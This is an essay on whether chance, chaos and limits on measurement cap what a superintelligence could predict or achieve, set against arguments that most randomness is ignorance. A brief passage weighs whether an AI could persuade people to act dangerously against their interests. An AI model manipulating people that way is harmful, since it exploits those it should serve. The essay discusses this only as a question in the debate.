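# Does randomness limit what artificial minds can achieve?

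## What randomness is and how it could limit a mind

People call an event random when they cannot predict its outcome, such as which way a tossed coin will land or whether it will rain on this day next year. A better mind might predict some of these events, but others might be impossible for any mind to predict. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because engineers may one day build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks but still has to obey physical law. If much of the world is unpredictable, such a system might achieve less than its intelligence would suggest.

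The classic example of a mind without that limit is an intelligence imagined in 1814 by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which later writers called Laplace's demon. It would know every force in nature and the position of every thing at a single instant, and it could analyse all of it. As translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, "nothing would be uncertain" to this intelligence, and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

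### What Laplace's intelligence would need

Such an intelligence could exist only if the world were deterministic, meaning that the state of things at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Many physicists think the world is not deterministic, because quantum mechanics in its usual form gives only probabilities for some events. However, deterministic versions of the theory exist.

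The intelligence would also need to know the exact state of an enormous region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright blue star has caught her eye. A month earlier that starlight was outside the solar system, so even a complete description of the solar system would have left it out. To foresee one month of events on Earth, an observer would need to know the state of everything within a light-month.

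Prediction also requires calculation, and according to the same entry, mathematical work in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries showed that no finite intelligence could have the computing power to predict the actual future of a world like ours, and that even an infinite one could not do so from inside that world. A predictor inside the world can also change what happens by making a forecast. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a device that acts against any prediction of its behaviour that it receives. An example is a lamp wired to stay dark when it receives the forecast "lit" and to light up when it receives the forecast "dark". The lamp obeys deterministic laws, yet any forecast it receives will be false, so an intelligence could avoid this problem only by keeping its forecasts from the lamp.

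Undecidability is a stranger obstacle that would limit even a silent observer with perfect knowledge. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes an imaginary pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990. The ball's starting position encodes data, and the bumpers steer the ball so that its path carries out a computation. Predicting whether the ball ever leaves the box is then equivalent to predicting whether a computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing had proved that no single procedure can do that for every program. But Moore's machine needs a starting position with infinitely many decimal places, which nobody can set or measure. A finite system has a finite number of configurations, and one could in principle list them all. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that such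 results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore thinks this dismissal is too quick, and other researchers point out that scientists use infinite models, such as a perfectly continuous ocean, to understand finite things. On the narrower question of what a mind can achieve, Wolpert's view seems more useful, because any mind that could be built would deal with finite objects and finite measurements.

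So Laplace's intelligence is a limiting case that no real mind could reach. The idea also combines determinism and predictability, which philosophers now distinguish. A deterministic world can be unpredictable to everyone who lives in it, and parts of a world with real chance can be highly predictable.

### Three things that go by the name of randomness

Objective chance is randomness in the world itself, which would remain even if a mind knew every prior fact. The best candidates come from quantum physics, such as the moment when a radioactive atom decays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains that chance belongs to the process that produces an outcome and cannot be identified from the outcome alone. A coin that lands heads after a toss looks the same as one that somebody placed heads up, but the placed coin isn't heads by chance.

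The weather is hard to predict for another reason, which is chaos. Forecasters use deterministic equations for the motion of the air, but they never know the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in their estimate grow until they make the forecast useless. The uncertainty that chaos amplifies therefore begins as ordinary ignorance of the atmosphere's present state.

An encrypted message looks like noise, but a fixed rule produced it from the original text and a short key. An eavesdropper who intercepts a long message may well have enough information to determine the original text and still fail to recover it, because trying every key would take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists call such output pseudorandom, meaning that it comes from a deterministic rule but nobody can tell it from random output with the computation available.

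A coin toss, the standard example of chance, is unpredictable mostly because we don't know its exact conditions. In a 2007 study, Persi Diaconis and colleagues found that a coin lands the same way every time if the starting conditions are precisely controlled and nothing interferes. Some physicists would still attribute a small part of the variation in ordinary tosses to quantum chance.

It can be hard to tell which of these is at work in a given case. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued from mathematical theorems that some processes fit deterministic and probabilistic descriptions equally well, however many observations anyone makes. Others dispute this conclusion, and an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle helps show why. Suppose one observer notes only which quarter of the table the ball is in, once every 30 seconds. The resulting sequence will be highly random. A second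 observer divides the table into squares two centimetres across and looks ten times a second, and this sequence will be "far from random". Both observers are watching the same ball, but they have different information sets, meaning everything a predictor has observed and may use.

### Entropy and the value of an observation

To say how much a given information set leaves open, one needs a measure of uncertainty. The standard one is entropy, the average uncertainty of an outcome in bits:

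entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

A matching way to score forecasts is log loss. If a forecaster gave probability q to the outcome that then occurred, the penalty is −log₂ q bits. Someone who gave it 100% pays nothing, someone who gave it 50% pays one bit, and someone who had ruled it out pays an infinite penalty. Over many forecasts the average penalty splits into two parts:

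expected log loss = −Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy, which does not depend on the forecaster's probabilities. The second is the divergence between those probabilities and the true ones, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The true probabilities depend on what the forecaster knows. In a deterministic world, every outcome has a probability of 0 or 1 for a mind that knows everything. For a forecaster with less information, the true probability of an outcome is how often it occurs among all the cases that look the same to that forecaster.

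Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with no pattern from one toss to the next. Its entropy is 0.88 bits per toss. Four forecasters who know nothing else about the individual tosses would do as follows:

| Probability given to heads | Expected log loss (bits) | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

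The forecaster who says 70% has reached the ceiling, the best performance any mind could reach on the task. Saying 90% scores worse than saying 50%, which would amount to admitting ignorance. Plain guessing has a ceiling too. Someone who guesses heads a fraction g of the time will be right with probability 0.3 + 0.4g, which reaches its maximum of 70% when they always guess heads. A superintelligence with the same information would also guess heads every time and be wrong on about three tosses in ten.

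Suppose that the tosses come from two machines, which take turns in no predictable order and each make half the tosses. One lands heads 95% of the time and the other 45%, so the overall rate is still 70%. A forecaster who can see which machine is about to toss faces an entropy of 0.29 bits with the first machine and 0.99 bits with the second, or 0.64 on average. The best possible accuracy rises to 75%. Seeing the machine lowers the limit by 0.24 bits per toss, which no amount of thought about past tosses could have done. A forecaster who sees the second machine becomes less certain than before, but an observation can never raise the average entropy of the outcome for someone who uses it properly.

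*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports this result from 350,757 coin flips. Anyone who sees which side is up before the toss therefore has a slight edge in predicting the outcome. If the coin landed on its starting side, say, 51% of the time, seeing that side first would reduce the entropy of the outcome only from 1 bit to 0.9997. A machine that measured the launch precisely enough could bring the entropy close to zero.

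This is why calling something "unpredictable" means little until one knows what information the predictor had. Yan and Rahal (2025) make this point about forecasts of people's lives in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. They divide the forecast error into a part that comes from using the wrong model, parts that come from measuring the outcome or the predictive features badly or incompletely, and a remainder due to inherent randomness. They call only the remainder irreducible. Many statisticians use the word more loosely, for whatever error is left with the data in hand, which is more practical as long as the data are stated. In this looser sense, irreducible error is what the best possible predictor would still get wrong with a stated set of information, and reducible error is what a better model or more computation would remove without new information. All 0.88 bits are irreducible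 for someone who cannot see the machines, but only 0.64 are for someone who can.

Yan and Rahal also argue that nobody can know how close a forecast is to the final limit, because nobody can know which features remain unmeasured. That seems right for open systems such as a human life, though not for the coin above, whose probabilities were fixed in advance. Estimates of a limit can still be useful. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) review methods for estimating the highest accuracy that a system allows. They point out that researchers can compare this figure with their best algorithm's accuracy to decide whether more work on algorithms is worthwhile. When the gap is small, any large improvement would have to come from better data.

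The split also separates the three sorts of randomness. Objective chance contributes to the entropy whatever a predictor has observed. Uncertainty that chaos amplifies contributes to it for any predictor whose measurements are imperfect. A code that takes too much computation to break adds nothing to the entropy if the intercepted text already determines the message, so the eavesdropper's whole loss is divergence. Without new observations, greater intelligence can reduce only the divergence. But a more intelligent mind may also work out what to measure next, and so lower the entropy it faces.

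### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Better measurement does help predict a chaotic system, but even a large improvement in measurement helps only a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) notes that scientists have no agreed definition of chaos, and that every proposed one has counterexamples. They usually work with the idea of a system that follows deterministic laws, never settles into a repeating cycle, and magnifies tiny differences in its starting state exponentially. On the billiard table, two balls that set off in almost the same direction stay close while they bounce off the straight sides. Each collision with the rounded obstacle widens the gap between them, and after several collisions their paths are no longer similar.

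The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the exponential rate of this growth. An initial error δ₀ becomes roughly δ₀e^(λt) after time t. The rate is an average, and the growth can be uneven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an error that grows by factors of 4 and 3, shrinks to a third of its size, and then grows by factors of 4 and 2. After five steps it is 32 times as large, an average factor of 2 per step.

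If Δ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until δ₀e^(λT) reaches Δ. Solving for T gives the formula in Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the subject:

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

When Δ is as large as the system's ordinary fluctuations, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average.

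Because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision, even large improvements in measurement extend it only a little. Consider a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1 and whose errors double at every step. A forecaster who measures the state to within one millionth and tolerates an error of one tenth can predict about 17 steps ahead. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Predicting twice as far requires a measurement 100,000 times better, and every further 17 steps requires another factor of 100,000. A more intelligent forecaster can't change the exponent, which is the rate at which errors grow, because it is a property of the system.

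Precision is also limited. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, list the sources of error that would remain for a superintelligence, including the finite precision of instruments, thermal noise and the quantum uncertainty in the state of every atom. If δ₀ has a minimum, then T has a maximum.

The simple formula misleads for systems that move on several time scales at once, such as the atmosphere, with its small eddies and large weather patterns. Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues, in *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, simulated a toy atmosphere that combined slow, large motions with motions about ten times faster and smaller. Very small errors grew at a rate of about 9.9. Once the errors were larger than the typical fast motions, the rate fell to about 0.5, because the predicted fast motions were already as wrong as they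 could be. A forecaster who needs only the large pattern can therefore predict much further ahead than the Lyapunov exponent suggests. However, extra precision helps much less once the error is small. Cutting a large error to a tenth extends the forecast by about 4.6 units of time, while the same cut to an error already smaller than the fast motions adds only about 0.23.

Some aspects of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Short-range forecasts can be good, and Heninger and Johnson point out that for the simpler chaotic systems, the long-run statistics stay predictable even after the particular course of events no longer is.

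Randomness puts a ceiling on performance at tasks that involve prediction. The headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, may differ a great deal from one task to another. It can be small because people are already nearly perfect, as at tic-tac-toe, or because the task is so hard that no mind could do it well. For the tasks people care about, the height of the ceiling and how close people are to it depend on how much of the remaining error comes from chance, how much from missing observations and how much from poor reasoning. A ceiling on prediction may not be a ceiling on achievement. Someone who wants a coin to show heads doesn't need to predict the toss if they can turn the coin over afterwards, so how much randomness limits achievement depends heavily on how often similar interventions are possible.

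## The case that chance leaves little room above human ability

Some researchers think that even a superintelligence would do little better than people at many important tasks, because success depends on events that nobody can predict. Heninger and Johnson developed one version of this argument for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They assume a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, so any limit on it also applies to every weaker system.

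AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares tic-tac-toe, which people already play almost perfectly, with chess and pinball. Human chess left plenty of room for improvement, as the best programs have been stronger than the best people since 1997. In pinball, people can't plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, and a superintelligence would be bad at this too.

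### The pinball calculation

Heninger (2023) works out the limit for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The table is flat and has no friction, so the ball keeps a constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

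Suppose that the player's estimate of the ball's position is wrong by a tiny distance δ₀. The real ball and the imagined one then approach the disk on parallel paths, and because the disk is curved, they hit it where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference is at least δ₀/R radians. A ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths separate at twice that angle. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least:

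δ₁ = 2L × δ₀/R = 5δ₀

Every further bounce multiplies the error by at least five. If the player starts with an error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, 12 bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, which makes it 2.4 cm or more. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if the imagined ball hits the next disk in the centre, the real one misses it completely.

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
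|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring ten times as precisely extends the prediction by only 1.4 bounces. Heninger thinks a superintelligence with better cameras and more precisely made equipment might predict the ball's motion after eight bounces better than people can, but could not predict it beyond 12.

Heninger bases the figure of 12 bounces on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. But the principle is less restrictive than this figure implies. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at one metre per second, the principle alone would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than an atom. Thermal motion in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the prediction long before that limit mattered. Even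 with that precision, though, the forecast would extend only to about 22 bounces, so the argument does not depend on exactly where the limit lies.

Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others, mainly because they keep the ball away from the parts of the table where it moves chaotically.

### Why long-term plans might gain little from intelligence

The calculation shows that chance sets a low limit on performance in one artificial task. The general claim that chance leaves little room above human ability also requires that important tasks depend on similarly hopeless predictions, and that people already do those tasks about as well as possible. Heninger and Johnson don't make that general claim, and say that many tasks undoubtedly still leave ample room for improvement.

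Heninger and Johnson give a reason to expect that some real systems are harder to predict than pinball. Long-run averages stay predictable in a simple chaotic system, but in other systems they may drift unpredictably, or a system can settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how it started. A superintelligence might find regularities in such systems that people have missed, but Heninger and Johnson argue that it could not recover most of the information that chaos had destroyed.

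Companies and countries may be systems of this kind. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) accept that AI will overtake people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery. People can judge work in these fields soon after it is finished, just as an engineer can check whether a bridge design will carry the traffic before anyone builds it. But nobody can be confident that a ten-year company strategy is good until the company has tried it, and by then the behaviour of many other people has affected the result.

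Barak and Edelman argue that better reasoning helps less in this second kind of work. A sophisticated forecaster can beat simple rules of thumb by a wide margin over short periods, but loses this advantage as forecasts near the prediction horizon. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises concentrating on a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are too hard for a simple rule to answer but not so uncertain that effort is wasted.

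Chance limits elaborate plans most, because their errors compound. Suppose a plan works only if 20 predictions in a row come true. A planner who is right 90% of the time will succeed in about 12% of attempts. If chance limits any planner to 92%, the best possible one will succeed in about 19%, which is a real improvement but still means the plan will usually fail. This calculation assumes that nobody can adjust the plan along the way, so it is a poor model for a manager who reviews progress every week.

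Barak and Edelman compare an AI that makes its own long-term plans with people who use AI tools for shorter tasks. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over its human counterpart, if any, than AI engineers have over theirs. They also think that such an executive would be hard to train. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a result the system can learn from falls exponentially with the number of steps. The system also couldn't go back ten years and try a different business decision, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move.

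Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive test scores of Swedish men at the army's entrance examination. Those who became doctors averaged 7.4, about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and economists averaged 7.0. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Barak and Edelman argue that fast and accurate reasoning is not the key to leadership, because leaders do not come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

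This evidence seems weak. In the same data, the average score of chief executives rises with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.2 and then 6.7, although large companies are presumably harder to run. AI Impacts points out that the pattern would also appear if companies had to trade intelligence against other qualities, such as charisma. And the scores cover only the human range, so they can't show what a mind far outside that range would achieve.

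AI Impacts agrees that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but argues that finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is itself difficult, so a more intelligent planner should keep some advantage. People are also bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts therefore thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

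### Uncertainty that more computing cannot remove

In pinball the trouble comes from measurement, but Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, has put more weight on the models any mind must use to represent the world. Nobody can simulate the world exactly, so a forecaster has to simplify it, and the resulting errors build up as the forecast reaches further ahead. According to Sotala's summary of the argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, extra intelligence brings only limited benefit beyond a certain point, because a mind would need exponentially more resources to evaluate all the possibilities.

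If a situation can develop in ten ways at each step, there are a million possible futures after six steps and a trillion after twelve. A computer a million times as fast could look only six steps further ahead.

Some of this error can be reduced in principle, but Lawrence argues that reducing it soon becomes impossible in practice. How soon depends on whether a mind must examine the possibilities one by one. The number of possible chess games also grows exponentially with their length, yet programs far outplay people while examining only a tiny fraction of them. Lawrence has also said that intelligence probably levels off far above present human ability, so his argument is much better support for the existence of a ceiling than for a low one.

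Lawrence remains unsympathetic to the idea of superintelligence. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) compares the promise of a superintelligence "singularity", in which AI improves itself without limit, to a 1920s carmaker's promise of a car that needs no fuel. In the same piece, Lawrence expects AI to transform the world as much as the car did. Lawrence (2026) repeated the comparison in *Information and Intelligence*, a talk given in October, and based it on thermodynamics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so every mind needs energy to process information.

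This rules out unlimited intelligence, but the limit is very high. According to figures that AI Impacts collected, the brain's energy supply could power between 10²² and 10²³ operations per second at Landauer's minimum energy per operation. Estimates that model the brain at the level of its neurons suggest it actually performs between 10¹² and 10¹⁷. If these figures are roughly right, physics would allow at least 100,000 times as much computing for the same energy. Lawrence says the mathematical work behind the comparison is far from finished.

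Benthall (2015) reaches a related conclusion in *Don't Fear the Reaper* by asking what a predictor could gain from rewriting its own program. The predictor starts with some beliefs and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting beliefs without evidence. Better data could keep improving its predictions, but it has to get that data from the outside world.

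This is a good argument against the idea that a mind could become an excellent forecaster merely by thinking about itself. It doesn't establish how far people's calculations fall short of perfect ones. A superintelligence could also buy instruments and run experiments, though how quickly and at what cost would depend on its surroundings.

### Complex systems that resist mathematical modelling

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith make the much stronger claim that artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI at least as intelligent as people, is mathematically impossible. They do not think engineers will ever build a machine that matches even the general abilities of a crow.

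They argue that the only way to build such an AI would be to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. That would require a mathematical model that could predict the system's behaviour, and they hold that nobody can make such a model of a complex system. They call a system "complex" if it is never in equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no stable set of possible states. The weather and the brain are complex in this sense, whereas a machine with thousands of parts may be merely complicated.

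The argument centres on a mathematical property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% per round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player has about as many good rounds as bad ones, and each pair multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the typical player has about 0.5% of the starting amount left, while the average is about 131 times the starting amount because a few extremely lucky players raise it.

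Learning from past data can mislead in a similar way. A machine-learning system that makes few errors on its training data will continue to make few errors if new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing cases from outside that distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results on future cases.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the missing guarantee. However, people also have to act in a changing world using what they learned from the past, and they manage without a complete model of it. If non-ergodic surroundings made intelligent behaviour impossible, people would not be intelligent either. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a brain is itself a complex system, while a computer can only run a model of one. Their case against machine intelligence therefore rests on the premise that a machine would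 have to copy the brain. This seems doubtful, because a machine may solve the same problem by other means, as chess programs do. The gamble is also less hopeless than it looks, because a player who understood it could stake only a quarter of their wealth in each round and would then typically gain about 0.6% per round.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that a perfect emulation of the brain is impossible in practice with current mathematics, which is weaker than showing that it is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith anticipated part of this reply in their book, comparing hopes for new mathematics to hopes that new physics might permit a perpetual motion machine. But a general law of physics forbids perpetual motion, and no comparably well-established law forbids useful approximate models of complex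 systems.

The publisher describes the core argument of Landgrebe and Smith's second edition (2025) as unchanged, and they defended it again in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They respond there to the claim that a brain, being physical, must be possible to simulate in principle. They argue that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and that even a perfect one would reproduce only a single course of events and would not predict how an open environment would develop.

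They also argue that high test scores are poor evidence of general intelligence in AI systems. One of their examples is OpenAI's audit of a well-known programming test, which examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and signs that several developers' models had seen some of the solutions in training. A model that has seen the answers will score too high, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct programs, which made scores too low. A leaked answer could not help a system solve a problem that nobody had solved before, so success on such problems would be better evidence against their thesis.

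### Whether people are already near the limit

Even if many events are unpredictable, AI could still do much better than people if people predicted the rest badly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most direct claim that people don't, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think few real-world tasks allow AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess. The main human weakness in chess is speed, which they consider irrelevant in most other areas.

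In many of those areas they see a high "irreducible error", which they define as "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", and they believe that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They name forecasting and persuasion as examples. They predict that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

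These predictions are unusually concrete for this debate, and forecasting tournaments can test the first. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that making it precise takes some care, because it is unclear how much to allow for human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that do not match how often events happen. They call these weaknesses minor, but miscalibration can noticeably worsen a forecaster's score. The forecaster who said 90% for the coin that lands heads 70% of the time incurred an avoidable penalty a quarter as large as the coin's entropy.

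Their definition also treats the limit as a property of the event, although it depends partly on what the forecaster knows. If an AI can take in far more relevant material than a team of people can, its limit is higher. The prediction therefore holds in general only if trained people reason almost perfectly from what they know and the extra material would add little. Narayanan and Kapoor state the prediction as a view about human abilities and do not estimate how much of the present error is unavoidable.

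On persuasion, they mainly argue that existing experiments ask too little of the people being persuaded. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others at most had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. These results are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Barak and Edelman are similarly sceptical, and observe that being far more intelligent than a dog does not help much in persuading it to give up a bone. AI Impacts adds that chaos in the brain might make a person's exact response impossible to predict. But a persuader who approaches a million people does not need to know in advance which of them will give in. AI Impacts also suggests checking how well the most effective human brainwashing works, but it had not yet done so.

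Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but argues that this does not imply people are near them, and concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. The research on expertise that Sotala reviews also shows why it is hard to judge from human performance alone how far people are from those limits. In some fields, experienced practitioners are hardly better than novices. In 1992 James Shanteau listed professions in which experts perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, and others in which they perform badly, including stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts.

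Chance could produce this pattern if it set a low ceiling that novices reached almost at once, but Shanteau explained the pattern largely by feedback. Weather forecasters face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, so they can learn from their mistakes. Where feedback is slow or unclear, people may stay far below the ceiling for their whole careers. Intelligence analysts, whose work is close to geopolitical forecasting, are on the list of poor performers, and we cannot tell from their record alone whether chance or a lack of feedback is the main cause.

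## The case that most apparent randomness is ignorance

If a lack of feedback explains why intelligence analysts forecast badly, the events they study look more random than they are. Some thinkers believe that most apparent randomness comes from ignorance in this way, and that a better mind could remove much of it. They start from the claim that a probability usually describes what a person knows rather than the event that person is trying to predict.

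### Probability as a description of knowledge

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued for this claim over many years. His *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) discusses the "mind projection fallacy", the mistake of treating one's own uncertainty as a feature of the outside world. People make this mistake when they treat a coin's 50% chance of heads as a physical property of the coin, like its weight. For Jaynes, a probability is a logical inference about a particular case from the information someone has, so two people with different information can give the same toss different probabilities and both be right.

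Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes this argument in *Probability is in the Mind* with a coin that you know is biased, but not in which direction. You know it doesn't land heads half the time. But you have no reason to favour either side, so the right probability of heads on the first toss is still 50%, and that number can't be a property of the coin.

Suppose the coin lands on its favoured side in 90% of tosses. The probability of heads changes as you learn more, while the coin stays the same:

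| What you know | Probability of heads on the next toss | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The coin favours one side | 50% | 1.00 |
| It has also landed heads once | 82% | 0.68 |
| It favours heads | 90% | 0.47 |
| Exactly how the next toss begins | close to 0% or 100% | close to 0 |

After one head, the coin is 90% likely to favour heads, so the probability that the next flip is also heads is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82%. Only seeing the launch can bring the entropy below 0.47 bits.

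Jaynes also studied the physics of tossing. His draft chapter, *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994), criticises the idea that probabilities are physically real things based on observed frequencies. According to *There is no such thing as a biased coin* (afiodorov, 2015), Jaynes spent an evening throwing various coins and managed to bias all of them at will. One way is to spin the coin flat, like a plate, with a slight wobble, so that it seems to tumble while the same face stays on top.

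If probabilities describe knowledge, we need to explain why almost everyone agrees on 50% for an ordinary coin and why the results bear them out. Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, point out that the coin obeys Newtonian mechanics, so an explanation has to connect the mechanics with the probability. A coin that spends half a second in the air at 40 full turns per second completes 40 half-turns. One more would change the result, so spinning it just 2.5% faster turns heads into tails. People can't control a throw that finely, so almost any spread of launches will produce about as many heads as tails. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference*, a review of Jaynes's work, suggests that people may mistake the odds for a property of the coin because very different assumptions about the microscopic details give nearly the same odds.

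Jaynes's account seems right about coins, but it leaves open how much of our ignorance a better mind could remove. The pinball player's uncertainty is also ignorance, since it concerns the ball's exact position, but no instrument could measure that position precisely enough to predict dozens of bounces. Objective chance, if it exists, would be an exception to Jaynes's account. To show that people predict far less well than is possible, one also has to show that they make poor use of the information they have or could easily get.

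### How much an ideal reasoner could learn from little data

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes its argument through a short story. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, and the light from one such change reaches Earth about every second. Each change gives one bit. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and almost all their scientists work on the message. They notice that it approximately repeats itself after 16,384 bits and that neighbouring groups of 32 bits are similar. They conclude that they are receiving a picture of 256 rows, with 512 cells per row and 32 bits per cell. The full picture contains 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive.

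The scientists develop two main theories from this single frame. In one, the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional world, and in the other it is a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the rest, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second frame arrives ten years later and fits only the five-dimensional theory. They have to make major revisions to the laws of motion after the third, because it shows how speeds change. By the fifth, they know almost exactly what they will see.

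Yudkowsky then claims that, in our own world, a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would already be considering Einstein's. In his view, even Einstein used evidence extremely inefficiently.

Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. One more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Even within these limits, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no observations can pick out one hypothesis from a million, and each frame in the story has over four million bits. Yudkowsky complains that people who hear of a limit tend to assume it is on a scale they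 are used to.

The story can't show how much an ideal reasoner would learn from real observations, because its author gave the message a structure that scientists could discover. How much the reasoner could learn about the laws of physics from the webcam depends on how many of its bits carry information about them.

### What a falling apple leaves out

Very few of them do, according to titotal, a computational physicist who published a long reply under that name in 2023. titotal accepts Yudkowsky's points that the laws of physics are short enough to write down and that a first image would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. Two frames of a slightly rotated apple could show that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and a third could show that they speed up as they move. After that, each frame mostly repeats the ones before it. A mind that already knows the apple falls with constant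 acceleration learns almost nothing from frame 21. More pixels don't help either if they record nothing relevant, as when the lens cap is on.

Newton's law is also very hard to see in such a video. It implies that two falling apples attract each other, but the video shows them falling side by side. For 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them by roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

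The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even subtler. Astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifted by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory implied, and later that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 0.0005 degrees. Neither effect would be visible in a video of an apple. titotal also asks readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

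Part of this disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to claim that a superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly likely, whereas Yudkowsky says only that it would be under consideration. The weaker claim is more plausible than titotal allows. As titotal points out, the apples would fall the same way if the camera were inside an accelerating spaceship. Einstein used this equivalence between gravity and acceleration to develop general relativity, so a mind with enough mathematics might reach the theory from the same starting point. But it would be one of many candidates, and the video would offer no way to single it out.

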